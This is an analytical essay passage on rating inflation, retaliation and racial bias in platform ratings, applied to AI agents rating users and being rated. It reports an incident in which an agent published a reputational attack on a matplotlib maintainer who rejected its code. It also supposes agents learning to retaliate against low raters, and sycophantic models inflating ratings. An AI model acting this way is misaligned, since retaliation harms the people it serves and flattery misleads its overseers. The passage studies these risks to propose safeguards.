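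When Slee left out the social dealings and used only honest raters, the ratings followed competence, and competent providers got about 500 visits each, compared with 200 for the rest. He then added 25 social dealings to each visit and made all the customers reciprocate. Every provider had a very high rating regardless of competence, and both sides were fairly content. When he made one customer in ten demanding, submissive providers got better ratings and slightly more business than those who stood up for themselves, but enjoyed the work less. These differences grew when half the customers were demanding. Slee concludes that rating systems mainly "impose a regime of servility" on service providers.

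Much of this follows from his assumptions. With 25 social dealings in each visit, a provider's competence can change a customer's satisfaction by at most 0.04 points, while the provider's attitude can change a demanding customer's satisfaction by nearly a full point. So ratings could hardly have followed competence. The simulation does show that almost uniformly high scores can still put pressure on the people who receive them.

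There is some evidence that reviewers learn to rate generously. *Inflation in Reputation Systems?*, an exploratory study of one platform community, divides reviewers' careers into newcomer, inflator and veteran phases. Newcomers who did not yet know the community's habits were less likely to inflate their ratings.

Slee attributes generous ratings to the relationship between customer and provider, while Filippas and colleagues attribute them to the harm a bad rating does. Under both explanations, people should rate things less generously than they rate other people. Slee notes that the distribution of film ratings on Netflix peaked at around 3.5 stars out of five, a score at which an Uber driver would lose his job.

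### Paying people to review

If dissatisfied customers tend not to leave reviews, a platform could pay them to do so. *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2022) analyses an experiment in which Airbnb paid for reviews between 2014 and 2016. The experiment covered 654,868 listings that had no reviews yet and whose guest had not written one within about eight or nine days of leaving. Airbnb sent the guests of half the listings an ordinary reminder and offered the guests of the other half a $25 coupon for a review.

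The coupon raised the share of guests who left a review from 24% to 37% and lowered the average rating from 4.48 to 4.41 stars. Ratings from earlier trips suggest that the guests who took the coupon were not habitually harsher. On this evidence, the coupon seemed to have brought in some criticism that would otherwise have gone unposted.

However, it didn't help later guests choose. Over the next 120 days, listings in the coupon group received about 1% more bookings, but the stays were about 1% shorter, and neither nights sold nor revenue changed detectably. Guests who stayed at these listings during the following year complained roughly as often as other guests. They gave slightly lower ratings and went on to book about 1% fewer nights on Airbnb, which suggests they were, if anything, a little less satisfied.

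Some of the reasons are specific to Airbnb. Most listings soon got a review anyway, and the coupon brought the median first review forward by only six days. Airbnb also showed star ratings only after a listing had three, and rounded the average to the nearest half star, so one frank rating made little difference.

But the reviews were also less informative. Guests who reviewed for a coupon had a worse time than other guests who gave the same number of stars, so their ratings were more inflated even though they were lower on average. In a blog post also called *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, Fradkin warns that more negative reviews can look more accurate without being so. An operator that tries to reduce inflation should therefore check whether its ratings have become better at predicting complaints, refunds or repeat business, because a lower average doesn't show that they have.

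### Sympathy for an AI agent

If guilt makes people generous, users should rate an AI agent more frankly than a freelancer, because the agent doesn't need the income to live on. A bad rating would cost the operator and the developer some business, but most users would feel little guilt about that, so *c* would be low in the model of Filippas and colleagues. Users might be kinder if they knew that the operator was one person working from home.

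People may be polite to machines, though. In experiments at Stanford in the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon, Paul Carney and others had students learn from a computer tutor, which gave them facts about American culture, tested them and then praised its own teaching. Some students rated the tutor on the same computer, and others on an identical one in another room. The first group gave it 5.6 on average and the second 4.5, perhaps because students did not want to criticise the computer directly. Each group had only ten students.

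Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people and found no difference; both groups averaged 5.7. (CASA stands for "computers are social actors", the theory that people automatically treat computers as they treat other people.) She suggests that politeness may wear off as a technology becomes familiar. She adds that participants today may assume that all computers are connected, in which case they could have been polite on both. Earlier studies with other machines had mixed results, and those that found people treating a machine socially tended to involve technology that was new at the time.

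A desktop tutor that never refers to itself as "I" is a poor stand-in for a modern chatbot, which talks fluently and may apologise for its mistakes. In a December 2024 survey reported in TechRadar's *I stopped saying thanks to ChatGPT*, 71% of British and 67% of American respondents said they were polite to AI. These people might still give an honest two-star rating, because saying "please" takes no effort and, unlike an inflated rating, doesn't mislead the next customer.

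People seem to respond more warmly when they think they are dealing with a person. Dolan (2025) reports in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* that participants told a chatbot more about themselves, and rated the conversation as more supportive, when they believed it was human. Kleinert and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that AI outperformed humans at establishing closeness only when they labelled it as human. *One size fits all?* reports that people were less considerate towards robots than towards humans. A more human manner can still help a chatbot. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, which partly replicated a 2019 study, found that a conversational tone increased users' sense of dealing with somebody, though the effects were generally smaller than in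 the earlier study.

Given these findings, users will probably rate an AI agent less leniently than they would a person. But none of the findings concerns a public rating that affects what happens to the agent, and people may give a known chatbot lower scores because they enjoyed the conversation less, not because they were more candid. Operators also have a motive to make users feel the sympathy for an agent that they would feel for a person. An agent could end every task by telling the user how much five stars would help it, without the embarrassment that might stop a driver from asking.

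### Ratings given by an AI

An AI that rates its users may be lenient because developers train models to be agreeable, and a sycophantic model might flatter customers in its ratings as it does in conversation. The operator may be happy with inflated ratings because it doesn't want to lose customers. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur et al., 2024) tested language models on marking answers to factual questions and found that they tended to be lenient, among other weaknesses. Those models are long out of date, and they were marking other models' answers. A model that is lenient in that task may be strict when it judges whether a paying customer was abusive or dishonest.

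Leniency doesn't have to lead to inflation. If a model always gives half a star too much, the operator can correct for it, provided that the scores don't bunch at the top. The operator can also check directly whether an AI rater's standards have slipped, by keeping a few hundred old conversations and having the model rate them again every month without seeing the earlier scores. If a conversation that got two stars in January gets three in June, the model has become more generous. Filippas and colleagues had to look for identical sentences because a human employer can't be made to forget a job and judge it afresh.

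The same check would be essential whenever the operator changed the model. Human raters lower their standards gradually and at different times, but a new model could change the standard for every user at once, so a user's score could fall from 4.8 to 4.5 even if they behaved as before.

Users therefore seem likely to be franker about agents than about people, while an agent's frankness about users will depend on how developers train it and what operators tell it to do. Both expectations still need testing with ratings that have consequences. To test users, an experimenter could show people the same mediocre work, tell half of them that a freelancer did it and half that an AI agent did, and tell some people in each group that their rating will affect future jobs. If sympathy is the main cause of inflation, knowing this should raise the freelancer's ratings more than the agent's. To test agents,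 the experimenter could have a model rate the same rude customer twice, once after telling it that a low score would close the customer's account.

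## Retaliation and reciprocity

Employers inflated freelancers' ratings even though the platform hid both ratings until both parties had submitted them. On a platform that publishes each rating immediately, customers have another reason to be generous, because the other party may give them a bad rating in return for one. Agents and users who rated each other might well have this problem. eBay had it for more than a decade and tried twice to fix it.

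### How eBay sellers answered bad ratings

Until 2007, an eBay buyer and seller could each rate a transaction as positive, neutral or negative, and eBay published each rating immediately. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) analysed about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007 in seven countries. About 70% of buyers and 70% of sellers left a rating. If they had decided independently, both would have left one in 49% of transactions, but both did in 64%. Sellers in particular waited for the buyer to rate first. They left a rating 87.4% of the time after the buyer had left one, and 51.4% of the time when the buyer had not.

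A bad transaction can annoy both parties, so their ratings should agree to some extent whoever rates first. But the correlation was 0.35 when the buyer rated second and 0.88 when the seller did. When both complained, the seller rated second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers typically took about 18 hours to answer a negative rating with a negative one, compared with three days if the buyer's rating had been positive.

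Sellers had a lot to lose from negative ratings. Cabral and Hortacsu found that a seller's weekly sales went from growing by 7% to shrinking by 7% after the first one. By retaliating, a seller could vent anger and warn later buyers, who could see the retaliation in the seller's history. The seller also gained something to trade, because eBay would withdraw both ratings if both parties agreed.

Buyers had reason to worry about their own scores. About 65% of the traders in one of the eBay samples had both bought and sold, and eBay combined the ratings from both roles into a single score. Many buyers protected themselves by waiting for the seller to rate first, as happened in most cases where only the buyer complained. An earlier paper, *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* (Klein, Lambertz and Stahl, 2016), had found that buyers became much more likely to leave a negative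 rating near the deadline, when the seller had little time to respond.

Other buyers kept quiet. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate by Dellarocas and Wood that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in 21% of transactions. Yet both sides complained in only about 1% of the transactions that both rated. Retaliation was rare largely because the threat of it kept buyers from complaining. An AI agent operator could likewise search its records for retaliation, find very little, and wrongly conclude that its users were speaking freely.

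Reciprocity also led buyers to rate many satisfactory transactions that they might otherwise not have bothered to rate. Sellers would often write to a buyer after a smooth sale and offer a positive rating in return for one. A fix that removed every chance to reciprocate might therefore leave eBay with fewer ratings.

### Two repairs in the laboratory

eBay considered two repairs. One was simultaneous reveal. The other kept the open ratings but let buyers add a second, one-way rating that the seller could not answer. Bolton and colleagues, who advised eBay on the change, compared both with the existing system in a laboratory market of 192 students.

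In each of 60 rounds, three buyers bid for a good that, at full quality, was worth between 100 and 300 units to each of them. The winner paid automatically, and the seller then chose a quality between 0% and 100%. Full quality cost the seller 100 units. Because payment was automatic, buyers could not cheat, and sellers had no legitimate reason to rate them negatively. Players switched between buying and selling, so a bad rating received as a buyer could later reduce a player's earnings as a seller.

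| | Open ratings | Simultaneous reveal | Open ratings plus a one-way rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who left a rating | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who left a rating | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Chance of high quality from a seller with a score of 10 | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Gain in the total value of trade | – | 16% (not significant) | 27% (significant) |

Under both one-way rating and simultaneous reveal, buyers rated goods of middling quality more harshly, and a high score better predicted what a seller would deliver. Only one-way rating produced a statistically significant gain in the value of trade. But each design had only eight independent groups of players, so the gain from simultaneous reveal may also have been real.

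RentACoder, a site for hiring programmers, had already switched to simultaneous reveal in 2005. After the switch, the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, although average ratings did not change significantly. Programmers also received fewer ratings, much as sellers did in the laboratory.

Simultaneous reveal also lets a dishonest seller who expects a bad rating keep it hidden until the deadline by not rating the buyer, and cheat other people in the meantime. The laboratory market did not include this weakness. The problem would matter less for AI agents, because the operator can make an agent rate the user at the end of every task. The user's rating could then appear as soon as the user gave it.

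### eBay stops sellers from criticising buyers

eBay chose the one-way rating and introduced it worldwide in May 2007. Buyers could now give one to five stars for the accuracy of the description, communication, shipping speed and shipping charges. eBay displayed only averages, and only after a seller had at least ten ratings, so that sellers could not tell who had given which.

The old public ratings remained alongside the anonymous ones, and some buyers rated the same seller differently in each. Among buyers whose anonymous ratings averaged one star, about 15% left a positive public rating, which helped them avoid retaliation. When a buyer gave one star anonymously, the seller retaliated 47% of the time if the public rating was negative and 0.4% of the time if it was positive.

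Buyers could thus complain safely through the anonymous ratings, but leaving a public rating was no safer than before. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018) found in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study* that sellers in eBay's electronics category still answered 37% of negative or neutral ratings with one of their own. In January 2008, eBay announced that sellers would be able to give buyers only a positive rating or none. It said that sellers left retaliatory ratings eight times as often as buyers did. The rule took effect in May.

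Klein and colleagues followed about 15,000 eBay users who had been selling in May 2007. They measured how well these sellers treated buyers using the anonymous ratings, which sellers had never been able to trace and which the 2008 rule left unchanged. The average rose from 4.71 to 4.76 stars. Scores were so bunched that this was enough to lift a seller from roughly the 40th to the 60th percentile. Sellers who had been below the median improved by 0.09 stars and those above it by 0.03.

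Sellers did not leave eBay at a higher rate after the change, so Klein and colleagues concluded that the sellers had started to behave better. Much of what buyers had complained about was easy to fix. In 470 negative comments from before the change, the most common complaint was poor communication, at 43%.

Hui and colleagues also found that buyers fared better. Negative ratings fell by half, although buyers now had less to fear from giving them, and the number of disputes that buyers took to eBay fell by 17%. But they attribute between 49% and 77% of the improvement to bad sellers leaving or selling less. They point out that the sellers Klein and colleagues studied had all been active a year before the change, which made those sellers less likely than most to quit, and that counting departures misses sellers who stay but sell less. When Hui and colleagues apply their method to Klein and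 colleagues' data, they still attribute about half of the improvement to bad sellers leaving or shrinking. Their own data cover all transactions in the category, so their account of who left seems more reliable. On either account, buyers got better service because sellers could no longer punish them for complaining.

eBay's leading two-sided rating system had therefore gained by becoming largely one-sided. eBay could manage without relying much on ratings of buyers because buyers pay before the seller ships anything, so a seller usually loses little more than time and a fee to a bad buyer. Amazon's marketplace worked similarly. Its sellers could rate buyers, but few did, and other sellers couldn't see the ratings.

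A host who hands a stranger his keys is more exposed than an eBay seller, and so is the public if an agent's user intends fraud. An operator of AI agents that stopped rating users would give up the main advantage of two-sided ratings over ordinary reviews. But it could limit its agents to reporting certain kinds of misconduct, such as threats or attempted fraud, rather than let them mark users down for any reason, as eBay had let its sellers do. Each report could include the part of the conversation where the misconduct occurred.

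### Simultaneous reveal on Airbnb

Airbnb kept ratings in both directions and changed only the timing of their release. In a randomised experiment in May and June 2014, some hosts and guests could still see each other's reviews as soon as they were submitted, while others had to wait. Airbnb extended the delay to everyone that July. According to *More Reviews May Not Help* (2021), reviews have since appeared only when both parties have submitted theirs or 14 days have passed since checkout.

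Holtz and Fradkin report that the change made negative text 12% more common in guests' reviews and 17% more common in hosts'. But guests gave 31% fewer one-star ratings, apparently because they could no longer retaliate for a host's lukewarm review. The two sides' reviews also became less alike.

These changes were small in absolute terms. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) shows in its appendix that the share of guests' reviews with negative text rose from 13% to 14%. The share of hosts' reviews with negative text rose by 0.18 percentage points, from about 3%. The average rating from guests fell by 0.25%, or roughly a hundredth of a star.

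If the new reviews were more accurate, worse hosts should have lost bookings to better ones, but Fradkin and colleagues found no reduction in adverse selection (a market's tendency to attract bad participants). In his blog post on paying for reviews, Fradkin calls this a failure to find benefits "even with large samples". Fradkin and Holtz later found no benefits from coupons either. Mantica suggests in *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews* that the effect on ratings may have been too small to change what guests booked.

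The contrast with eBay probably has several causes. eBay stopped sellers from giving bad ratings, whereas Airbnb hosts could still criticise guests, though not in response to a guest's review. Airbnb guests may also have feared retaliation less, or they may have held back mainly because they had met the host and liked him, which simultaneous reveal doesn't change.

It did have the unexpected benefit that people wrote more reviews, and wrote them sooner, apparently because they wanted to see what the other party had written about them. After one side had submitted a review, the chance that the other would follow within a day rose by 39% for guests and 74% for hosts. Users of AI agents might be just as curious, so an operator that received too few ratings could offer to show users the agent's rating of them once they had submitted their own.

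### An agent that sees its own rating

An AI agent could retaliate as eBay users did, by responding to a low rating with one of its own. Training could produce this behavior even if the agent felt no anger and had no livelihood to protect. Suppose a developer trained a model to earn high ratings and let it rate users after seeing theirs. Once users learned that giving a low rating got them one in return, they would give higher ratings, and the training would reward the model for retaliating. A model might also learn to retaliate by imitating the many angry replies people have written.

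An incident in February 2026 shows that an agent can respond to rejection by attacking someone's reputation. Shambaugh, who describes it in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. An agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change to the code, and Shambaugh turned it down because the project requires every contribution to involve a human who understands it. The agent then looked up his past work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. In a second post it listed "fight back" as one of its lessons, and it later apologised.

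Shambaugh thought nobody had told the agent to write the post, and Willison (2026) also thought it had acted with considerable autonomy. The person running it later came forward. The case is only an approximate parallel, because the agent was responding to a rejection of its work, not a rating, and had no rating system in which to retaliate. A single incident also can't show how often agents behave like this. An operator could measure this by giving agents identical conversations with different ratings attached and comparing the scores they then gave the users.

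Simultaneous reveal would largely prevent this kind of retaliation. It may work better than with people, because the operator can keep the user's rating out of the model's input. But Airbnb eventually publishes both reviews. If an agent keeps notes on its users, or can look up their past ratings, a one-star rating from March might affect how it scores the same user in April. The operator should therefore permanently hide individual ratings from its agents and show them averages at most, as eBay did with its anonymous ratings. The user could still see what the agent had written about him.

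### An agent that can tell the user is unhappy

Simultaneous reveal hides the user's rating while the agent is choosing its own, but the agent can still tell when that rating is likely to be bad. The user may have written "that's the wrong week again", asked for the same correction three times, or given up halfway. All of this is in the transcript of the conversation, which the agent would normally use to rate the user.

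The laboratory market provides some evidence that people retaliate on such guesses. Under simultaneous reveal, the correlation between the two sides' ratings was still 0.41, even though buyers had no way to misbehave. A seller who had delivered poor quality could presumably guess that the buyer would rate him badly and do the same in return. The sellers could base their guesses only on the quality they had chosen to deliver, while an agent would have the user's exact words.

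A sycophantic AI model might instead try to placate a dissatisfied user by giving him a better rating than he deserves. Rudeness also makes users harder to rate, because a user who insults the agent while pointing out a mistake is both misbehaving and making a fair complaint.

An operator could separate these effects with edited transcripts. It would take a conversation in which the user behaved acceptably and make two copies that differ only in the user's last message. In one he writes "Thanks, that's perfect", and in the other "This is still wrong, please do it again". If the model gives him a lower score in the second copy, it is penalising him for being dissatisfied. With a few thousand pairs, the operator could measure the penalty quite precisely and repeat the measurement after each update to the model.

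To reduce the penalty, the operator could have a separate model rate the user after seeing only his requests, not his comments on the results. Or the agent could rate the user just before handing over its work. On eBay, sellers who rated first gave a neutral or negative rating only 1.17% of the time, according to Hui and colleagues. Either method would miss abuse that begins when the user sees the result, so the operator would need another way to report it.

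### Worse service from the operator

The operator can retaliate even if its agents are fair. It knows which account gave which rating, and it decides how quickly a user's requests run, which model handles them and how often the user must verify their identity. It might put users who complain a lot at the back of the queue because they are expensive to serve. Uber already treats harsh raters differently by discarding the ratings of riders who consistently give low ones, though those riders lose only their influence on drivers' scores.

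Users who complain could also get worse service without anyone intending to punish criticism. This would happen if agents gave those users low scores and an operator reserved its best service for users with high scores. AI companies already restrict users who break their rules, so they have the means to limit service for users with low scores.

eBay's experience shows how much depends on whether the rated party can trace a complaint, since sellers retaliated against 47% of very dissatisfied buyers who complained openly and almost none who complained only anonymously. But eBay stood between the two parties and could keep the buyer's ratings from the seller. An AI operator is often in the position of both eBay and the seller, and simultaneous reveal can't hide a rating from the company that collects it.

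An outside body could collect the ratings instead and pass on only averages. If the operator insisted on collecting them itself, an auditor could open pairs of accounts that set the same tasks in the same words, with one account giving five stars and the other giving two stars. After a few months, the auditor could compare how long each account waited, which models served it and how often the agent refused its requests. This would detect worse treatment of low raters whether or not the operator intended it.

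### Users who fear losing access

Users may soften their ratings even if no agent or operator ever retaliates. Most eBay buyers who stayed silent couldn't know whether a particular seller would retaliate, but the possibility was enough to deter them. A user who relies on an agent for his daily work would have more to lose than a buyer who risked one negative rating, particularly if he couldn't easily switch to another operator.

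Simultaneous reveal would probably make some of these users franker. On Airbnb, it brought out criticism that some guests had been withholding, though only in about one more review in a hundred. It would reassure a user worried that the agent would answer a bad rating with one of its own. But it would do little for a user worried about his account, because the operator could still act on the rating after the reveal.

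Users who are cautious about ratings could also become cautious while working with the agent. A user who believes the agent is scoring his manner may hesitate to contradict it, ask for a third correction or stop it mid-task. These interventions control an agent better than a star rating given afterwards, so a score that discouraged them could weaken supervision. The operator could promise that complaints and corrections never count against a user, but users who would be harmed by a low score may not believe it.

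An operator could measure how much this fear affects ratings by randomly splitting users who have used the same agent for the same kinds of task into two groups. It would invite one group to rate the agent through their accounts, and the other through a form run by an outside body that does not pass on names. If both groups were equally likely to respond and the anonymous ratings were clearly lower, some users in the first group were probably holding back.

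## Discrimination in ratings

Anonymous forms and simultaneous reveal encourage people to rate candidly. If their opinions depend partly on the other person's race, gender or accent, candid ratings will reflect more of that bias. The third premise is that two drivers who drive equally well, or two users who behave equally well, get about the same rating.

### Five stars or a thumb

The best evidence from a working platform comes from Botelho, Jun and colleagues' *Scale dichotomization reduces customer racial discrimination and income inequality* (2025), which analysed 100,759 jobs and 69,971 customer ratings from a company that matches households with home maintenance workers in the United States and Canada. At first customers rated workers from one to five stars, and white workers averaged 4.79 while non-white workers averaged 4.72. White workers got top marks 86.9% of the time and non-white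 workers 83.4%, according to Rotman Insights Hub's *When star ratings turn sour*.

The platform used a worker's average rating to set their share of the revenue from later jobs. Franklin notes in *Racial earning gap in gig work eliminated through new rating system* that a drop of a tenth of a star or less could move a worker into a lower pay bracket. Non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned, so a 1.5% difference in average ratings accompanied a 9% difference in pay.

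The platform then replaced the stars with a thumbs up or thumbs down, without announcing the change. White workers now got a thumbs up 95.9% of the time and non-white workers 95.4%. Among workers who joined after the switch, white and non-white workers earned the same for the same job.

The Institute for Gender and the Economy attributes the change to the options each scale gives customers. On a five-star scale, a mildly prejudiced customer can give a non-white worker four stars for work that would earn a white worker five, and still consider four a good rating. To express the same prejudice with only two options, the customer would have to rate good work as bad, and few do.

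In follow-up experiments, online participants rated equally good work by white and non-white workers. Some participants held what the researchers call "modern racist" beliefs, meaning that they were unwilling to admit that racial inequality exists. On the five-star scale, these people rated non-white workers low more often than other participants did, but their beliefs had less influence on the two-point scale. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*, the researchers' own summary, reports that changing the instructions also helped. When the experimenters kept the five stars but told participants to consider only whether the work was good or bad, those with stronger modern racist beliefs rated non-white workers more favourably. DeCelles, one of the researchers, calls this "the most interesting discovery" in the Erb Institute's *How One Simple Design Change Helped Eliminate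 Racial Bias in Customer Ratings*.

The platform switched everyone at once, so no group of customers kept the five-star scale for comparison. It also changed the question, since the new form asked whether the customer would use the worker again. The experiments partly address these problems because they varied the scale while holding the work constant. But the racial gap may have shrunk rather than vanished. Under the five-star scale, non-white workers received less than the top rating 27% more often than white workers (16.6% against 13.1%). Under the thumbs scale, they did so 12% more often (4.6% against 4.1%), which could be chance or a small remnant of the same bias. The study covered only men, and the researchers ask for replications.

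Earlier experiments, reported in *Simulation Experiments On (The Absence of) Ratings Bias in Reputation Systems* (Thebault-Spieker, Kluver and colleagues, 2017), had found no racial or gender bias. Participants recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, rated simulated freelance work. In the first of four experiments, they read a critique of a school essay beside a photograph of the critique's supposed writer, a black or white man or woman who was always called Alex. The experimenters made half the critiques poor by cutting the middle sentences from each paragraph. Participants rated these much lower, but their ratings showed no bias by race or gender. The later experiments used larger photographs, names that signaled race and gender more clearly, and a second kind of task, and they also found no bias.

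These findings conflict less than they seem to. Thebault-Spieker and colleagues calculated that any bias in their experiments was probably below 0.2 stars, and the gap on the home-services platform was only 0.07. Measuring a gap that small reliably takes tens of thousands of ratings. Participants in an experiment may also guess its purpose and behave better than they would at home. By contrast, a customer who spends an hour with a plumber may mark him down for things that never appear in a written critique, such as his accent. Platform data alone can't separate that from prejudice or from real differences in the work. Dennin's *Data shows race and sex bias is costly for gig economy workers* describes a study of 13,500 profiles on the freelance sites TaskRabbit and Fiverr that also linked race and gender to reviews, but the study had the same limitation.

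### Two drivers and a 4.6 threshold

A gap of 0.07 stars does more damage on a platform that removes everyone below a cut-off than on one that only displays averages, where it might be harmless.

Suppose two Uber drivers drive equally well in a city where the minimum average rating is 4.6, and each has 500 ratings. The first has 405 fives, 65 fours and 30 ones, which average 4.63. The second has the same record except that 35 passengers, one in 14, gave him a four where they would have given the first driver a five. His average is 4.56, so only he loses his job, although none of those 35 passengers thought the ride was bad. Sixteen such ratings would have been enough to put him below the minimum.

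On a two-point scale, if everyone who gave four or five stars gave a thumbs up instead, both drivers would have 470 thumbs up out of 500. The two-point scale wouldn't help against a passenger so prejudiced that he would give a good ride one star or a thumbs down.

The damage that biased ratings do across a workforce depends on how tightly scores cluster. Suppose drivers' averages follow a bell curve around 4.80 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and the platform sets its cut-off at 4.6. About 0.6% of drivers fall below it. If passengers take 0.07 stars off every driver in one group, 5.2% of that group fall below the cut-off, more than eight times the share without the bias. If the standard deviation were 0.20, the same bias would raise the share from 16% to 26%, a factor of 1.6. Rating inflation makes the problem worse because it crowds scores into a narrow band near the top and leaves the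 platform little choice but to set its cut-off just below that band.

Uber described its rating exclusions to Fortune (2020) as steps against bias, but they would miss most discriminatory ratings. A rider who gives white drivers five stars and other drivers four has a high average, so Uber would not discard his ratings as consistently harsh. Uber would have to compare his ratings of drivers of different races to detect the bias.

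### Customers' bias and the employer's responsibility

Employers in the United States may not dismiss workers because of their race, even if customers prefer staff of another race. Rosenblat, Barocas and colleagues (2016) argue in *Discriminating Tastes* that ratings can produce the same result indirectly. If passengers rate drivers of some races lower and Uber dismisses drivers with low ratings, drivers can lose their work because of their race without anyone at the company considering it. Ratings on eBay and Airbnb mostly inform other customers, whereas Uber uses them directly to decide whether a driver can keep working.

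They had no data on Uber's ratings by race and called it an open question whether passengers were biased. They relied on findings from elsewhere, such as an experiment in which an iPod advertised on Craigslist drew fewer and lower offers when the photograph showed it in a Black person's hand. They also expected a driver who sued to face three obstacles. Title VII, the US federal law on employment discrimination, protects employees but not independent contractors, and Uber classifies its drivers as contractors. Uber could also defend ratings as a business necessity, since no manager can watch so many drivers. Finally, only Uber has the data that would prove discrimination.

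It is also hard to say what a fair rating would be. A rating is meant to record how satisfied the customer was, so a prejudiced customer who truly enjoyed the ride less has reported accurately. Rosenblat and colleagues conclude that changing his rating is a moral decision rather than a way of correcting an error. The answer is clearer when ratings are used to oversee conduct, because a score that falls because of the driver's race is a worse guide to how he drives, even if the passenger gave it sincerely.

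Most of their remedies would need the platform's cooperation. It could publish ratings and dismissals by group, check low ratings against data from the driver's phone, give less weight to the most biased raters, or require a specific reason for each low rating. It could also hide names and photographs from raters, which helps little when rater and driver share a car but may suit remote work. Checking ratings against recorded behaviour means more surveillance of drivers. This concern is weaker for an AI agent because the operator usually keeps a record of what the agent did, although that record also contains what the user wrote.

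### Liu v. Uber

Uber removed Thomas Liu, a driver in the San Diego area, in 2015 after his average fell below 4.6. Liu is Asian, comes from Hawaii and speaks with a slight accent. In 2020 he sued on behalf of all non-white drivers whom Uber had removed, or might remove, over their ratings. His main claim was disparate impact, which doesn't require proof that the employer intended to discriminate. An employer can be liable for a practice that applies the same rule to everyone but harms one racial group more, unless the practice is necessary for the job.

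The trial judge dismissed four versions of the complaint. He wrote that it was "hardly fanciful to suspect" that the practice hurt minority drivers, but he wanted facts specific to Uber. To try to provide them, Liu's lawyers emailed a survey to about 20,000 drivers who were their clients and got 4,093 responses. Among white respondents, 17.4% said Uber had deactivated them over their star ratings, compared with 24.6% of Asian, 24.1% of Black and 16.9% of Latinx respondents. An economist put the odds of such results at 1 in 10,000 if race had played no role.

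The odds did not matter because the survey had asked the wrong question. It began "If you have been deactivated by Uber", so drivers who were still working had no proper answer to give. The judge used an example to show how this could mislead. Suppose there are 100 white and 100 Black drivers, and Uber removes five from each group over their ratings, plus 15 white and five Black drivers for other reasons. Ratings then account for half of the Black removals and a quarter of the white ones, even though Uber removed the same number of drivers from each group over ratings. In a follow-up, more than half of the respondents who had originally answered "no" said that Uber had never deactivated them.

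The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, took Liu's side on appeal. Its *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2023) argued that a plaintiff who has not yet seen the employer's records need only make a disparity plausible, and that published research on biased ratings was enough to do so. It cited a case in which a Black applicant could challenge an employer's rule against hiring people with felony convictions by using statewide incarceration rates for Arkansas.

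The Ninth Circuit appeal court upheld the dismissal on 24 June 2024 (Ninth Circuit, *Thomas Liu v. Uber Technologies, Inc*, 2024). The three judges agreed that the research "raises an important concern about rating systems" but found that it offered too little evidence about Uber itself. They also rejected a claim of intentional discrimination, because knowing that passengers may be prejudiced is different from intending the result. The EEOC (2024) backed a request for a rehearing and called the panel's standard too high. The court denied the request on 6 August, according to Law360's *Thomas Liu v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (2024).

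No court examined whether Uber's ratings are biased. The case ended before Liu could demand Uber's records. Rosenblat and colleagues had predicted this obstacle, the third they described. A table of driver removals by race would have answered the question far better than a survey of the lawyers' clients.

A driver who brought the same complaint today could expect less help from the EEOC. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Discrimination Charges* (2025) reports that the agency planned in September 2025 to close all pending charges based solely on unintentional discrimination, with few exceptions. The EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on such discrimination, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Workers can still take these claims to court themselves, as the law firm Venable's *Another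 Blow to Disparate Impact* (2025) points out.

### A review in place of a stereotype

Ratings can expose workers to customers' prejudice, but they can also displace it. For *Reducing Discrimination with Reviews in the Sharing Economy*, Cui, Li and Zhang (2020) created fictitious Airbnb guest accounts and asked real hosts for a room. The accounts varied in whether the guest's name sounded white or African American and whether an earlier host had reviewed the guest.

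| Guest's account | White-sounding name | African American-sounding name |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 47.9% accepted | 28.8% accepted |
| One positive review | 56.2% accepted | 58.1% accepted |

One review closed a gap of 19 percentage points, probably because many hosts knew nothing about the guest and had used race to guess how he would behave. Once another host had vouched for him, they no longer needed to guess. Hosts who simply disliked Black guests would have kept refusing them, so the result suggests that such hosts were a minority, or at least that they also responded to reviews. Even a blank review helped, perhaps because it proved that someone had hosted the guest before, but a guest's own assurance that he was tidy and friendly did not help. *No matter what the name, we're all the same*, a survey of research on discrimination in home-sharing and ride-sharing, also reports that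 this research recommends reputation systems as a remedy.

To get that first review, however, a guest has to find a room. At these acceptance rates, that would take about two requests for a guest with a white-sounding name and between three and four for one with an African American-sounding name. In the experiment, both kinds of guest had equally good reviews, but on a real platform a host writes the review and may be as biased as the customers who rated the home-services workers.

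Ratings therefore help against prejudice when people choose a stranger, but can make it worse when they assess him afterwards. The benefit is largest where people would otherwise know nothing about him. Without a record of a new user, an operator might decide whether to trust him by his country, his name or his English. A fair record of his past conduct would be a much better basis. The operator could get much of this benefit from a simple note that the user has completed ten tasks without misconduct. Such a note leaves little room for a prejudiced rater to mark him down slightly, as a fine-grained score would allow.

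### Ratings of an agent called Emma or James

An AI agent has no race or gender, but its operator may give it a name, a voice and a face, and users may then judge it by their expectations of people. In *Are Machines Gender Neutral?* (1997), Nass, Moon and Green had students use computers that spoke with a recorded male or female voice. The students rated a female-voiced computer as the better teacher of love and relationships and a male-voiced one as the better teacher of computing, though the material was the same. The experiment was small, and the computer-tutor study from the same research programme failed to replicate, so the finding needs support from newer work.

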